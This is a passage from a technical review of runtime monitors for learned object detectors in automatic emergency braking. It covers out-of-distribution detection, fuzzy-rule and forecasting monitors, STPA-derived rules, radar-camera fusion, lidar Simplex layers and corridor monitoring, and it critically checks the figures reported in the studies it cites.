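Cai and Koutsoukos therefore look for many small p-values close together. For ordinary images, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a cluster near 0 is suspicious. In its simplest form, one test they describe starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/(2√p) for each new p-value. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the score by 0.71, while 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the score from 1 to 125, and a long run of ordinary images pulls it towards zero.

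In the simulation, heavy rain made the distance estimates so poor that the car could crash. The monitor detected the rain in less than 1 s and produced very few false alarms. That is quick enough for weather, but a car moving at 20 m/s can cover almost 20 m in that time, nearly the whole 22 m it needs to stop. The method would therefore often be too slow for a single strange object that appears at close range.

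The guarantee on false alarms also assumes that the order of the images carries no information. But consecutive images on a real road are nearly identical, so one odd-looking lorry can produce dozens of small p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos reduce this dependence by drawing several reconstructions from a single image and testing them together. The guarantee also puts no bound on how many unfamiliar images pass unnoticed or how often the detector is wrong, and this limit has no similar remedy.

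### Sharing a processor with the detector

A monitor also takes computing time from the detector. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, ran both on one small processor that had to finish each image within 250 ms. In their design, the car brakes if either the detector finds an obstacle or the monitor finds the image unfamiliar. The car then misses an emergency only if both fail or run late, but either one alone can cause ghost braking. Giving the monitor a veto over the detector instead makes ghost braking less likely, but one false alarm from the monitor can cancel a correct detection.

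They gave a missed hazard three times the weight of needless braking:

risk = 3 × P(missed hazard) + P(needless braking)

A search then compared combinations of image size, threshold and monitor type to find the one with the lowest risk. The best combination gave the detector slightly smaller images, which left time for the monitor to run. Monitors that rebuilt the whole image missed their deadline too often. A version that stopped after the compression step and checked whether the resulting numbers were unusual did better. At five images a second, the processor could not keep up with any combination. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) had worked on the same problem in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, where switching to 8-bit arithmetic made one monitor more than four times as fast with little loss of accuracy.

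Yuhas and Easwaran report a 42.3% reduction in risk in their abstract, but their table of best designs shows risk falling from 0.634 to 0.210, or about 67%. Most of the remaining 0.210 comes from needless braking, which implies that the car would brake unnecessarily on more than one image in ten. Most of the images they generated showed heavy rain, which the monitor was meant to flag. Their result supports designing the two networks together, but it is also a good reason not to let an OOD alarm trigger emergency braking by itself.

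### Estimating the detector's uncertainty

The detector's own confidence score is the measure of uncertainty that takes the least computation, but neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, as Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) point out in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*. Engineers can get a better estimate by training several networks separately and measuring how much their outputs differ. A variant that requires training only one network runs it several times on the same image, with different parts switched off at random each time. The monitor raises an alarm if the outputs vary widely. Every additional run takes time or hardware.

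This works best when the detector has found something doubtful. If every run misses an obstacle, the results agree and the monitor does not trigger. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a control system for self-driving cars, includes two simulated examples of this failure or its consequences. In one, an uncertainty monitor did not trigger while animals crossed the road. In the other, a car with the same kind of monitor hit a pedestrian in its lane. Two examples cannot show how often this happens.

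Monitors that use the detector's own scores are also affected by its weaknesses, so retraining the detector can make an unchanged monitor less reliable. Henriksson tested three such methods at intervals while four networks were training. The methods separated familiar from unfamiliar images better as the networks became more accurate, then got worse once the networks began to memorise their training images. In the worst cases, the methods could not distinguish real images from random noise.

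### Unfamiliar images and wrong detections

An unfamiliar image is often harmless. A detector that never trained on a street with Christmas lights may still find every pedestrian in it. Even a wrong answer may not matter. In an example from Sharifi and colleagues, a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance.

The reverse problem, in which the object detector fails on a familiar-looking image, is more dangerous. An image of an ordinary street on a grey afternoon looks like thousands of training images, but the object detector can still miss a child half hidden by a parked car. An OOD detector is unlikely to raise an alarm, because the image as a whole is not unusual. More training data does not eliminate these errors, because some images contain too little information for a reliable answer.

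Researchers usually grade OOD monitors on how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Henriksson argues that, for practical use, it is better to measure how often the detector is wrong on the images the monitor accepts. Each threshold then has a coverage, which is the share of the detector's output that the monitor accepts, and a risk, which is the error within that share. A stricter threshold lowers both, and plotting them against each other across all thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve.

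Engineers can use this curve to find a threshold that meets a safety requirement. Henriksson's example is a network that assigns every pixel in a street scene to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Accuracy is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, and risk is 1 minus accuracy. Suppose the network must meet two requirements: at least 95% accuracy, which means a risk of at most 0.05, and at least 50% coverage. Without a monitor, it does not meet the first. When the monitor rejects enough pixels to bring risk down to 0.05, coverage falls to 62%, and the network meets both. If the first requirement were 98%, no threshold would meet it, and the engineers would have to train the network further, narrow the ODD or reconsider the requirement.

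The example uses the network's own training images, so new images would probably give a worse curve. A more serious problem for emergency braking is that the 38% of pixels the monitor rejects could include most of the pedestrians, and the average would not show this. A useful curve for AEB would measure coverage separately for people in the car's path and count consecutive errors, because one missed image is harmless but ten in a row may be fatal. Henriksson suggests a requirement of this kind for sequences of ten images, but could not test it because the data had too few labelled images per second.

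### Learning where the detector fails

An ODD monitor needs a list of permitted conditions. Engineers cannot write this list from experience alone for a learned detector, because the conditions that cause its mistakes may look ordinary to people. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) derives the list from the detector's mistakes.

They ran a publicly available detector on about 8,750 images from a large driving dataset and recorded where it missed an object. They described each image by its weather, type of road and time of day, by whether it was blurred or low in contrast, and by numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. Their monitor sorts images with similar conditions into clusters and represents each cluster by a typical example, its prototype. A new image belongs to a cluster to the degree

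μ = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²),

where d is the distance between its conditions and those of the prototype, and σ measures how spread out the cluster is. Membership is 1 at the prototype and ½ at a distance of σ. Because membership is a matter of degree, engineers call the resulting rules fuzzy. Each rule has the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, expect the detector to miss something" or the opposite. The monitor learns from one image at a time, first predicting and then correcting itself, so engineers can continue its training after they update the detector.

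Training on 6,127 images produced ten clusters, eight of which predicted reliable detection. The other two covered very dark city streets on clear nights and some overcast city streets in daytime. Surprisingly, a snowy city street in daytime counted as reliable. Salvi and colleagues wrote the results as an operational design domain (ODD) in the format of ISO 34503, a standard for describing such domains, and excluded the two unreliable clusters. The exclusions give the brightness, contrast and clearness of a single prototype, so they don't define how dark is too dark. The researchers also assumed that another monitor would detect when the car left this ODD.

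A scenario in which a car has stopped ahead links missed objects to crashes. The tracking software drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images a second, the 14 misses take 1.4 s. The crash rate calculation is simpler and assumes that every missed stopped car causes a crash. It multiplies the estimated miss rate per image in permitted conditions (0.23) by the probability of meeting a stopped car (0.0022 per image, or one every 500 m at 40 km/h), which gives about 0.0005 crashes per image.

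Taken literally, that means a crash about every three minutes. The true crash rate must be far lower, because a crash requires the detector to miss 14 times in a row, but separate photographs cannot show how often that happens. The calculation shows how to link a detector's errors to a safety target, but its result is too loose to support a claim that the car is safe.

### What the fuzzy monitor gained and what it cost

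Salvi and colleagues also compared their monitor with four others on images that they had kept out of training. They used three measures, which amount to simple shares of all the images:

- Safety gain is the share in which the detector was wrong and the monitor raised an alarm.
- Residual hazard is the share in which the detector was wrong and the monitor stayed silent.
- Availability cost is the share in which the detector was right and the monitor raised an alarm anyway.

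The comparison was run twice, first with every missed object counted as an error, and then with only the misses that were hazardous in the stopped-car scenario.

| Monitor | Safety gain, any miss | Availability cost, any miss | Safety gain, hazardous misses | Availability cost, hazardous misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
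| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

In the table, the fuzzy monitor has the lowest safety gain in both tests and catches none of the hazardous misses, although the abstract states that it increased safety more than its rivals did. Salvi and colleagues argue that a detector restricted to favourable conditions leaves little for a monitor to improve. This is hard to accept for the first test, in which the detector missed something in roughly 40% of images.

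The monitor's main advantage is that it rarely interferes. It raised an alarm on about 3% of images, and in the first test 55% of those alarms were correct. Its safety gain was 0.018, compared with about 0.013 for random alarms at the same rate, so the rules contain some information about when the detector fails, but not much. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by raising false alarms on 77% of images, which is too many for drivers to keep the system switched on.

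Two features of the data weaken all of these comparisons. The hazardous misses amount to only about a dozen images, and the monitors may not all have been tested on the same images. Safety gain and residual hazard together equal the detector's own error rate, so their total should be the same for every monitor in each test. In the first test, it ranges from 0.40 to 0.47.

### Forecasting a violation

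Sharifi and colleagues take a different approach and try to predict danger directly. Their monitor does not need access to the detector's internal values or training data, which carmakers often lack when they buy a detector from a supplier. It requires a safety measure that engineers can calculate at every moment. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway by camera, they used

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 m,

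which is negative while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero when it breaks the limit. The monitor receives recent values of y, the camera network's recent output, and conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. A second network then forecasts a range of values for y over the next 3 s, the time they allow for a person to take over.

Engineers can choose how pessimistic the alarm should be. If they use the median forecast, the monitor raises an alarm when a violation is more likely than not. If they use the 99.5th percentile, it raises an alarm when the forecast chance of a violation is at least 0.5%. In a simulated lane-keeping car, the best forecaster caught 63% of violations with the median, and 88% of its alarms were correct. With the 99.5th percentile, it caught 98.5% of violations, but about 61% of its alarms were correct.

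For the limit on the aircraft's distance from the centreline, the pessimistic setting caught nearly every violation, and 92% of its alarms were correct. These figures probably overstate how well the monitor predicts violations, because in many runs the aircraft steadily followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one, and a violation that has already begun is easy to predict. For the limit on the aircraft's heading, the same setting caught 93% of violations, but only 31% of its alarms were correct.

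Forecasting suits emergency braking in one respect, because it ignores detector errors that do not endanger anyone, but y is difficult to obtain. The aircraft's position was available without the camera, whereas a braking system may depend on its detector to know that a pedestrian exists. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the forecaster receives a history of an empty road and predicts that the road will stay empty. Radar could supply the missing distance in some cases. Time is also short, since a pedestrian who appears 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s is 1.5 s away, half the length of the forecast.

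### Deriving rules from a hazard analysis

Engineers can also write a monitor's rules themselves, starting from the accidents they want to prevent. One procedure for this is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Engineers use it to identify commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if no component has broken. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used STPA to build monitors for a simulated AEB.

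They began with losses, such as injury in a collision, and the hazards that lead to them, such as an unsafe distance to the object ahead. Next they drew the control loop, in which the AEB controller sends a command to the brakes and a status signal to the speed controller, which operates the throttle. For each command, they considered the four ways it could be unsafe, from being absent to lasting too long. They then traced each unsafe command to possible causes in the data, the software or the communication between components, and wrote a rule that each cause would break.

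In one scenario, the AEB controller brakes but fails to update its status signal. The signal still indicates that the AEB is inactive, so the speed controller keeps the throttle open while the brakes are on. The rule for catching this fault is that if deceleration exceeds a set value, the status signal must not be zero. When Gautham and colleagues injected the fault into the simulation, the gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. A monitor on the AEB controller detected the rule violation well before that point. Monitors on the speed controller and the network detected no fault, because both were handling the false signal correctly.

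In a second scenario, the location of a monitor affects how early it detects an attack. An attacker floods the car's internal network with messages, which delays the distance and speed data sent to the AEB controller. A rule on the controller requires the car to be slowing whenever TTC is shorter than the time needed to stop. The car eventually breaks that rule, but a monitor that times the messages raises its alarm much earlier.

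Rules of this kind are exact, need little computation and are easy to trace back to a named accident, which helps engineers produce the evidence that ISO 26262 requires. They are much less useful against perception errors. No runtime rule can check directly whether the detector has missed a pedestrian, because the car has no ground truth to compare with the detector's output. Rules about TTC use the distance that the sensors report, so they are still satisfied when the pedestrian is missing from the data.

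Engineers can still use the analysis to find out why a detector fails if they extend it to the training process. A missed pedestrian, for example, may result from a gap in the training images, which better data would fix. But only two of the 31 studies that Qi and colleagues surveyed modelled development as well as operation.

Hazard analysis also helps engineers decide which errors should trigger an alarm. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that checks only objects within a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance, and the hazard analysis determines how much error the monitor tolerates within it. According to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), other engineers start from the safety case and choose what to monitor based on the claims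 that the evidence has to support.

### Who checks a learned monitor?

Autoencoders and violation forecasters are also neural networks, so if engineers cannot trust the detector without a monitor, it is fair to ask why they should trust the monitor. Salvi and colleagues raise this objection to earlier designs that used one opaque network to predict the failures of another.

One reply is that the monitor does not need to be perfect as long as it fails at different times from the detector. If the detector misses 5% of hazards and the monitor overlooks 10% of those misses, only 0.5% get past both. This arithmetic requires the failures to be independent. If low sun blinds both networks through the same camera, the share of hazards that get past both can be close to 5%. Yuhas and Easwaran assume independence in their risk formula, both between the two networks and from one image to the next. They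 concede that the second assumption is unrealistic because the weather hardly changes between consecutive images.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) accept that a neural network will never be free of errors and propose a statistical guarantee for the network and its monitor together. The monitor records the network's internal values for many past decisions and groups decisions with similar values into boxes, some good and some bad. It accepts a new decision that falls into a good box and rejects one that falls into a bad box. The more past examples a box contains, the more tightly engineers can bound its error rate. With 3,000 independent examples and no errors, for instance, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

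This guarantee is modest. At ten images a second, an error rate of 0.1% allows one error every 100 s on average. Images from the same drive are also far from independent, so 3,000 of them may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, an assumption that fails when the car meets something new. Bensalem and colleagues left combining the separate bounds into one overall guarantee to future work. They also note that a monitor can achieve perfect safety by rejecting every input, so a guarantee means little without a figure for availability.

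Engineers can also test the monitor as rigorously as they test the detector. *EvoEye* (2026) searches for failures that the current monitor does not detect, then adds them to the monitor's next round of training. Most searches for dangerous scenarios look for situations in which the car fails, so this approach finds weaknesses in the monitor that ordinary testing would overlook, but only in scenarios that the simulator can produce.

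The most convincing reply is to keep the monitor simple enough for people to inspect. The fuzzy rules are that simple, but their poor results show that a readable monitor can still be weak. Rules from STPA are both readable and effective within their narrow scope. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* applies the same principle to obstacles, using geometric checks on lidar data that can run on a cheap microcontroller. These checks can establish that something solid is in the way without relying on the camera or training images, though they cannot recognise it as a pedestrian.

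## Checking the detector against other sensors and simple rules

A monitor that reads the same camera image as the detector tends to fail on the same scenes. Engineers can reduce this risk by comparing the detector's output with other evidence, such as a radar echo, a laser scan, a second network or a geometric rule. They must also decide how much evidence to require before braking. Requiring more tends to reduce ghost braking but increase missed emergencies.

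### Requiring agreement or accepting either sensor

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of real hazards and each report a hazard in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both report a hazard (an AND rule), a miss by either sensor prevents braking, so the car misses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of hazards. Ghost braking requires both sensors to be wrong, which happens in 0.01² = 0.01% of empty scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a hazard (an OR rule), it misses only 0.05² = 0.25% of hazards but brakes in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of empty scenes.

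With three sensors, the car can brake when at least two detect a hazard. If each sensor independently misses a share m of hazards, this rule misses 3m² − 2m³ of them. The same formula gives the rule's false alarm rate if m is instead each sensor's false alarm rate and false alarms are also independent.

| Braking rule | Missed hazards | False alarms | Braking starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 1% | The sensor reports the object |
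| Two sensors, AND | 9.75% | 0.01% | The slower sensor reports it |
| Two sensors, OR | 0.25% | 1.99% | The faster sensor reports it |
| Majority of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | The second of the three reports it |

Majority voting reduces both errors, but it needs a third sensor that can detect the same objects. All of these figures apply only if the sensors fail independently, and the gains shrink when one cause, such as fog, affects several sensors.

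The last column matters most when there is little time. If the radar immediately reports a pedestrian 30 m ahead but the camera takes another 0.5 s, an AND rule delays braking by as long as waiting for five more images. That delay was enough to turn a safe stop from 20 m/s into a collision. Light braking during the wait again prevents the collision. If the camera never reports the pedestrian, however, braking at 3 m/s² only reduces the impact speed from 20 to 14.8 m/s.

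Before the software can apply any of these rules, it must work out which radar echo belongs to which object in the image. NVIDIA describes a method that scores every pair by how well the two objects match in position, velocity, direction and TTC, and by how well their detection histories match. A matching error can make an AND rule fail even when both sensors have detected the pedestrian, because the software treats the two reports as separate, unconfirmed objects.

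### Weighing the evidence

An AND or OR rule requires the same evidence in every situation. Estimating the probability that each object exists is more flexible. *Sensor Fusion as an Enabling Technology for Safety-critical Driver Assistance Systems* (2010) discusses this approach for an AEB system with a camera and a radar.

In the example above, a report is 0.95/0.01 = 95 times as likely when a hazard exists as when none does, so it multiplies the odds of a hazard by 95. The absence of a report multiplies them by 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. If one sensor reports an object and the other doesn't, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.8.

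On an open road, the probability of a hazard before either sensor reports one might be 0.1%. A report from only one sensor raises it to about 0.5%, while reports from both raise it to 90%. Near a busy crossing, where the starting probability might be 10%, a report from only one sensor raises it to 35%. If hard braking prevents ten times as much harm as a false alarm causes, it is worthwhile above 9%. The calculation therefore works like an AND rule on the open road and an OR rule at the crossing. To use it, engineers need defensible error rates for each sensor in each kind of scene, which are hard to obtain.

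Engineers can also combine the sensors' data earlier, before each sensor has produced its own list of objects. The research institute imec calls this cooperative fusion. Its paper *Radar and video* reports that, in difficult scenes, imec's pedestrian detector scored 15% better than one that merged finished lists, on a measure that penalises misses heavily. But combining data early makes the two sensors less useful as checks on each other, because an error in one can affect the other.

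### Agreement between radar and camera on the road

Production systems have combined radar and cameras for more than a decade. Scania introduced such a system for trucks in September 2013, according to MathWorks' *Model-Based Approach to Resource-Efficient Object Fusion for an Autonomous Braking System*. Tesla's early AEB used an AND rule. NHTSA found that it "requires agreement" between camera and radar before it brakes, as quoted in a reposted Verge article. Tesla moved to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to The Brake Report, and a car without radar cannot make this check.

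In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing its path near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The evidence does not show that the AND rule caused the crash. According to EHS Today, the NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing truck and could not do so. Popular Science's *Tesla’s fatal crash can’t be blamed on software errors* reports that NHTSA, which also investigated the crash, likewise described the AEB as a technology for avoiding rear-end collisions. An OR rule would not have helped if neither sensor's software treated a crossing truck as a reason to brake.

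### A geometric check with a guaranteed range

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes, including Williston, in which the car failed to detect something in its path or disregarded it. The paper proposes a separate safety layer that uses lidar to check for missed obstacles. The layer follows the Simplex architecture, in which a simple component that engineers can verify takes over from a complex one when necessary.

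Their safety layer doesn't classify obstacles, because a car only has to stay out of the space they occupy to avoid a collision, whatever they are. The layer needs a strict limit on how far the lidar can overestimate a distance, whereas an underestimate only makes the car brake early.

A lidar sends out several beams, one above the other. On a flat road, the points where neighbouring beams land are nearly level. When a beam hits an obstacle, the line between neighbouring points suddenly becomes steep, and the software treats a change of more than 10° as the start of an obstacle. Since the beam angles and the height of the sensor are known, engineers can calculate the minimum height h that guarantees detection at a distance x:

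h ≥ kx + c,

where k and c depend on the sensor and the software. They can then calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop:

v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL.

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the processing delay, and D is the distance at which detection is guaranteed, minus a safety margin. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, such as the back of a saloon car, the simulated system had a limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). This corresponds to a guaranteed distance of about 21 m, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 m.

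Bansal and colleagues tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs. Below the speed limit, a car whose main detector had missed the obstacle did as well as a car that braked from the start. The researchers also ran the lidar software on 16 scenes recorded on real roads, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison listed 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none were true misses. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other ten to a single vehicle that the software had split into two boxes. This is encouraging, but the researchers were judging their own system, and all the scenes were recorded in clear weather.

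The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not apply to a pedestrian crossing the road. It also depends on the lidar's range, which Bansal and colleagues estimate falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. With a range of 10 m, their formula gives a speed limit of about 12 m/s. With a range of 1 m, there is no guarantee, because the lowest beam first reaches the road 3.9 m away.

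### The cost of braking for everything nearby

A safety layer that can brake without the main detector's agreement works like an OR rule, so it reduces missed emergencies but increases ghost braking. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured both effects in simulation, with a lidar check as the safety layer. When they hid an obstacle in the car's lane from the learned driving system, the car crashed in all ten runs without the lidar check and in none with it. When they put the obstacle in the next lane, where it posed no danger, the lidar check stopped the car so often that the car completed only one run in ten.

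To remedy this, they give the safety layer the lane boundaries that the learned system has detected. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. With this change, the car completed seven in ten runs.

Safety engineers usually keep unverified output out of a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues argue that using unverified lane boundaries there is acceptable because lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, and because a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger. Their proof covers the case in which only obstacle detection fails. If both fail, the car may ignore a real obstacle that the original safety layer would have braked for, and they accept this slightly higher risk. In their test system, both outputs come from the same network and sensors, so a single bad input could plausibly cause both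 to fail.

A stricter design separates the safety monitor from the learned controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover that sends camera images only to its learned controller. The safety monitor uses only lidar, discards points above the rover's height and groups the remaining distances by direction.

### Looking only where the car will drive

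The monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* reduces needless braking without using learned lane data. It receives the path that an automated car plans to drive, and raw scans from its own lidar, which sits low at the front. It processes them in four steps:

1. It moves an outline of the car along the planned path and records how far the four corners swing to each side. The outermost positions form the edges of a corridor that contains everything the car's body will sweep.
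2. It cuts the corridor off at the braking distance and removes the parts that the lidar cannot see.
3. It discards laser returns from outside the corridor, groups the rest into objects and tracks them from scan to scan.
4. It checks each object against the braking rules.

There are three braking rules, and meeting any one of them is enough. The first uses position alone, because a new object's speed is not yet reliable. It applies to an emergency zone of length

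s = vτ + v²/(2a) + buffer,

where τ is the delay before braking. At 30 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 7.5 m/s², the zone is about 6.3 m long plus the buffer. The monitor commands a stop if an object blocks enough of this zone in two scans in a row, or in a single scan if it is both wide and very close. This rule stops applying to an object once the monitor has a stable track of it.

The second rule uses the object's motion. It applies if the object will still be in the corridor when the car arrives, and if either the time left to start braking has almost run out or avoiding a collision already requires the car's full braking force. These conditions must hold for three scans in a row.

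The third rule covers partial evidence. The monitor scores position (P) and urgency (T) from 0 to 1 and combines them:

R = 1 − (1 − P)(1 − T).

The system brakes if the combined score R is at least 0.89 in two scans in a row and the object's motion indicates a collision. Two scores of 0.7 give an R of 0.91, which meets the threshold, though neither score would alone.

### How well the corridor monitor worked

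The first test compared the corridor with two simpler monitoring areas. In simulation, a car drove at up to 30 km/h on straight roads and on bends with radii of 6 to 26 m. The researchers placed a cylinder 0.6 m high at the outer edge of the area the car would sweep, so every run would end in a collision unless the car braked.

| Monitored area | Obstacles missed | Collisions after a stop command |
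|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram that adapts to speed and steering | 0% | 36.1% |
| Strip traced by the two rear corners | 57.74% | 1.03% |
| Corridor traced by all four corners | 0% | 0% |

On tight bends, the parallelogram covered too little of the outer edge, so the monitor detected the cylinder only when it was already within the braking distance. The rear-corner strip often missed the cylinder because the front of the car swings wider than the rear. The strip's collision figure looks good, but apparently only because it leaves out the runs in which the monitor never commanded a stop.

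The second test applied the braking rules to 200,000 simulated encounters with a braking car ahead and 200,000 with a pedestrian-sized object crossing the road. The monitor braked in all but 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with the car ahead, and those 75 were slow approaches to a stopped car. This part of the test provides almost no evidence about ghost braking, because only 18 of the encounters would have ended without a collision if the car had not braked.

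The results for crossing objects were much worse. The monitor failed to brake in 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions. It also braked in 1.12% of the 71,497 encounters in which the object would have passed safely.

It issued a brake command in 75.8% of crossings, but even this figure overstates the benefit because a command did not necessarily prevent a collision. On average, the command came 0.35 s before the expected impact, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 s to respond. In the remaining 0.15 s, a car braking at 7.5 m/s² slows by at most 1.1 m/s. The researchers accept late braking because they expect the main system to handle most crossings earlier.

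The 400,000 encounters also used simulated object positions with added noise in place of laser scans, so they did not test the lidar processing and braking rules together. The monitor gets the planned path from the main system, and if the car departs from that path, the monitor checks the wrong area. A car with a human driver has no planned path, so an ordinary AEB system would have to predict the car's path from the steering angle and speed.

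### Voting among learned detectors

*Connected Dependability Cage* proposes comparing several learned detectors that use different sensors and models. A camera and a lidar cover different areas, so comparing everything they detect would produce many harmless disagreements. The monitor therefore checks only the speed-dependent zone around the car.

For each object in the zone, the monitor compares the detectors' estimates of class, distance and size. If they differ by more than the tolerances from the hazard analysis, the monitor reports an inconsistency. The system then excludes the detector whose estimates differ from the majority and combines the outputs of the others. It also records the inconsistency for engineers to use in retraining.

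Voting works well when detectors make different mistakes. If two of the three were trained on similar images and both miss a person lying on the road, the system excludes the only detector that was right. Comparing object classes can also create disagreements that don't matter for braking. If one detector reports a pedestrian and another reports a cyclist in the same place, the car should brake either way.

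The researchers tested the monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, with one camera detector and one lidar detector. They put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera detector classified the box as a truck, while the lidar detector found only a few points and assigned no vehicle class. The monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. The test did not show that the monitor can identify which detector is faulty, because two detectors that disagree provide no majority.

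In a separate test, an autoencoder-type monitor flagged a person lying on the ground as unfamiliar, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the detector on the recorded images, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This test demonstrates retraining on a scene the system had already encountered. The researchers gave no error rates for either test. They also did not test the planned switch to a rule-based lidar system, which would identify vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as cylinders, a shape that a person lying down might not fit.

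### Acting on the worst plausible reading

A car can also correct for perception errors measured in advance, which requires no second check at the moment of braking. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) describe this approach in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Suppose the camera software reports a car 30 m ahead, and in earlier tests the true distance for that reading ranged from 22 to 33 m. The corrected system acts as if the distance were 22 m.

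Miao and colleagues learned these ranges from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated positions, collected in simulated driving under 20 weather conditions. They trained a network that produces a slightly different answer each time it runs, then ran it repeatedly to get a set of possible true states for each reading. A risk formula picks the most dangerous state in the set, and the ordinary controller responds to it.

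They prove that this keeps the car safe under three assumptions. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, the true state must always be in the set, and any action that is safe in the most dangerous state must also be safe in the others.

The test used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but in only nine with the learned perception system, all under clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the driving time.

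Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to violations of the second assumption, because the true state sometimes fell outside the set. In separate tests, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The choice of controller also seems to matter, since nine of the 12 failures involved one of the three steering controllers, while the correction worked in every unsafe run with one of the other two.

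This method is difficult to apply to AEB because the worst error there is missing an object, whereas the cruise-control test always had a car ahead. When the detector reports an empty road, it may have missed a pedestrian. The car will brake on empty roads if the set of possible states includes a missed pedestrian, but otherwise the correction cannot make it brake for a real one. The method is therefore better suited to correcting the distance to an object that the car has already detected.

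### What geometry can and cannot establish

Lidar cannot show whether an object is worth braking for. A plastic bag blowing across the road reflects laser light, and a rule based only on position treats it as an obstacle. The corridor monitor partly avoids this by ignoring objects below a minimum size, which is higher for objects that don't touch the ground. It would ignore a small bag in the air but could still brake for a large one on the road. Raising the minimum would prevent more needless stops, but it could make the monitor ignore a small animal or part of a fallen load.

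A camera could identify the bag, but letting it cancel the geometric check would make the car rely on the learned detector again. Whether that reliance is worthwhile depends largely on speed. At 30 km/h, stopping for a bag is usually just a nuisance, so it makes sense to let a simple rule brake on its own. On a motorway with traffic close behind, the same stop could cause a serious crash, so the case for requiring a second sensor to confirm the object is much stronger.

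Geometric rules also predict movement poorly. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb and one about to step into the road can look the same in a laser scan, and both are outside the corridor. Classifying an object as a pedestrian and detecting which way they are facing can help a learned system predict their movement and brake earlier.

A lidar return is stronger evidence of an object than a missing return is of a clear road. Very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces may not reflect enough light back to the sensor, and a thin object can fall between beams. Lidar is therefore more reliable as a reason to brake than as a reason to veto braking. A veto is easiest to justify when the lidar clearly detects flat road where the camera detects a pedestrian, as would happen if the camera system mistook a shadow for a person, and the air is clear enough for the lidar to have detected a real person there.

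## What happens after a monitor raises an alarm

Unlike a factory press, which can usually stop when one of its sensors becomes unreliable, emergency braking has no safe default. If the car ignores a doubtful detection, it may hit someone, and if it brakes, the car behind may hit it. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), most studies of monitors do not investigate what the vehicle should do after an alarm. The usual responses in complex vehicles are to return control to the driver or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a highway.

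The choice also depends on the detector's output when the alarm began. If the detector was reporting a pedestrian, the software must determine whether to brake for that detection. If it was reporting an empty road, there is no braking request to block, and any braking would be for an object the detector has not found.

### Five possible responses

The table assumes a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 9 m/s², and a driver who needs 0.8 to 1.3 s to react.

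| Response | What it assumes about the driver | Time needed to avoid a real collision |
|---|---|---|
| Veto the detection | Is watching and will notice a real hazard unaided | 1.9 to 2.4 s from when the driver notices |
| Brake on a simpler channel | Nothing | 1.1 s, plus any delay in switching |
| Warn only | Will understand the warning and brake | 1.9 to 2.4 s from the warning |
| Brake gently | Will brake harder if necessary | 3.3 s at 3 m/s² if the driver does nothing |
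| Switch AEB off and tell the driver | Will notice the message and drive without relying on AEB | The message must come well before any emergency |

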